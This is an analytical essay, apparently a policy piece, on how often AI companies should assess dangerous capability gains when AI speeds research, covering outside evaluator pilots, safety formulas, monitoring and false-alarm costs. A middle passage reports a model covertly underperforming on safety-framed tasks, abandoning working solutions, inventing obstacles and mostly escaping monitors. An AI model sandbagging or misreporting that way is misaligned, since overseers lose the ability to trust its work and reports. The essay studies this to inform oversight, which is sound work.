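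Much can still stay hidden under the terms of the pilot by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models and selected alignment tests. Transluce may ask for more access and will report any requests OpenAI refuses. It may examine at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about it. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

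Transluce does not consider the pilot's access comparable to the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also calls the pilot much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but agrees that the programme falls short. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

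These arrangements help with lead time only if the evaluators examine the pace of progress and can report it quickly. METR examined the pace at Anthropic, but published its assessment 2.8 months after starting work there. If analysis takes that long, the formula gives a safe interval between assessments of less than a week at a doubled pace. The pilots by Apollo Research and Transluce concern alignment. A ban on publishing results about internal models would hide an internal speedup until release. A permanent team could report faster by updating an existing analysis every month instead of starting over.

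### If AI speeds up the response as well

The safe intervals so far assume that building safeguards takes three months whatever the pace of AI progress. But the models that speed up capabilities research can also write monitoring software, search for security flaws and analyse test results. If they make the response *s* times as fast, the formula becomes

*T* ≤ *G*/*m* − *A* − *R*/*s*.

With both *m* and *s* at 2, the safe interval is 6 − 1 − 1.5 = 3.5 months, much longer than two months. If analysis speeds up by the same factor, the interval is four months.

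| Multiplier *m* | Response at its old speed | Safeguards *m* times as fast | Safeguards and analysis *m* times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 months | 5 months | 5.3 months |
| 2 | 2 months | 3.5 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 0 months | 2 months | 2.7 months |

The objection is strong, since it makes a tripled pace manageable in the example, but it doesn't justify a fixed schedule. Even if everything speeds up together, the safe interval falls from eight months to four when the pace doubles, so the company has to assess itself twice as often.

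OpenAI's statements give some support for a large *s*. In August, the company wrote that it expected models to drive most security work soon and was investing in using them to test its defences continuously. It also aims for its automated monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems leave detailed logs of their work and that a company can monitor these systems continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with human staff.

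Other steps depend on people. OpenAI's teams are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had to decide separately for each research workload whether it could safely resume. At Anthropic, the chief executive and another senior official approve each risk report, and outside reviewers get 30 days to comment. Faster models don't shorten the 30-day review unless someone changes the rule, and reviewers may need all of that time if they have more to read. Chan and colleagues point out that automated researchers produce more experiments and code for people to check, while a company may employ fewer people who understand that work.

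If such human steps take up half of the three-month response, doubling the speed of the other half reduces *R* to 2.25 months, and the safe interval at a doubled pace is 2.75 months. If AI did its half instantly, the interval would be 3.5 months, the same as if the whole response were twice as fast.

AI may also be less helpful with safety work than with other research. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some tasks when they were framed as safety research, and that the model did not disclose this. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behaviour.

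A crude calculation that treats completion rates as speeds shows why the hidden shortfall matters. If AI doubled the speed of capabilities work and sped up safety work by a factor only ten sixteenths as large, *s* would be 1.25. A company that assumed *s* was 2 would choose to assess every 3.5 months. Its safeguards would take 2.4 months instead of the expected 1.5 and be ready almost a month late.

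The finding may not apply to most safeguards. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, gave it an understandable reason to object. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of those cases. A model may have no such doubts about setting up logs or tightening network security. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol also showed essentially no gap. Still, a company should measure *s* on its own safety work before using it to justify a longer interval. GovAI's proposal to compare productivity gains between safety teams and other teams would provide that measurement.

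A more dependable way to save time is to start the response before the analysis ends. OpenAI's framework calls for work on safeguards as soon as a system appears likely to cross a threshold. The company did this with Astra, requiring extra monitoring from 7 August, 25 days before it confirmed the crossing. If the analysis and response overlap completely, together they take only as long as the longer of the two, and the safe interval between assessments at a doubled pace of progress rises from two months to three.

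### What frequent assessment costs

Money is probably the smallest obstacle to more frequent assessments. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. Six such assessments a year would take a little over three person-years, which a company with billions of dollars in revenue could easily pay for. Experienced evaluators are scarcer, and each assessment also takes up the time of the researchers who answer the evaluators' questions. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* adds that companies have a reason to rush tests required before a release, because the tests delay the release.

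Rushing assessments can cancel out the benefit of doing them more often. If the pace of progress doubles, an assessment has to start within two months of the crossing to leave enough time. Suppose a thorough assessment every two months detects 90% of crossings, while a hasty one every month detects half. Two hasty assessments would together detect only 75%. Each would have to detect about 68% to match the thorough one, and more if they share a blind spot, because repeating a test that doesn't measure research judgement will not reveal it. Anthropic's reason for moving to six months was therefore sound, even though six months is too long if the pace doubles.

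More frequent assessments also produce more false alarms. If each assessment has a 5% chance of reporting a crossing that has not happened, a company that runs two a year has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. With six a year, the chance is 26%, and with twelve it is 46%. Staff who have seen several false alarms may take the next warning less seriously, and managers may ask for stronger evidence, which lengthens the detection delay again.

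The delay that a false alarm directly causes depends on how the company responds. If each false alarm led to a two-week pause, like OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning in August, six assessments a year would cause about four days of unnecessary delay on average. Halting all development until the company had built new safeguards would cause a much longer delay. It therefore makes sense to respond to a weak signal with steps that are easy to reverse, such as extra monitoring, an early full assessment or a start on the slowest safeguards, and to require stronger evidence for a long halt.
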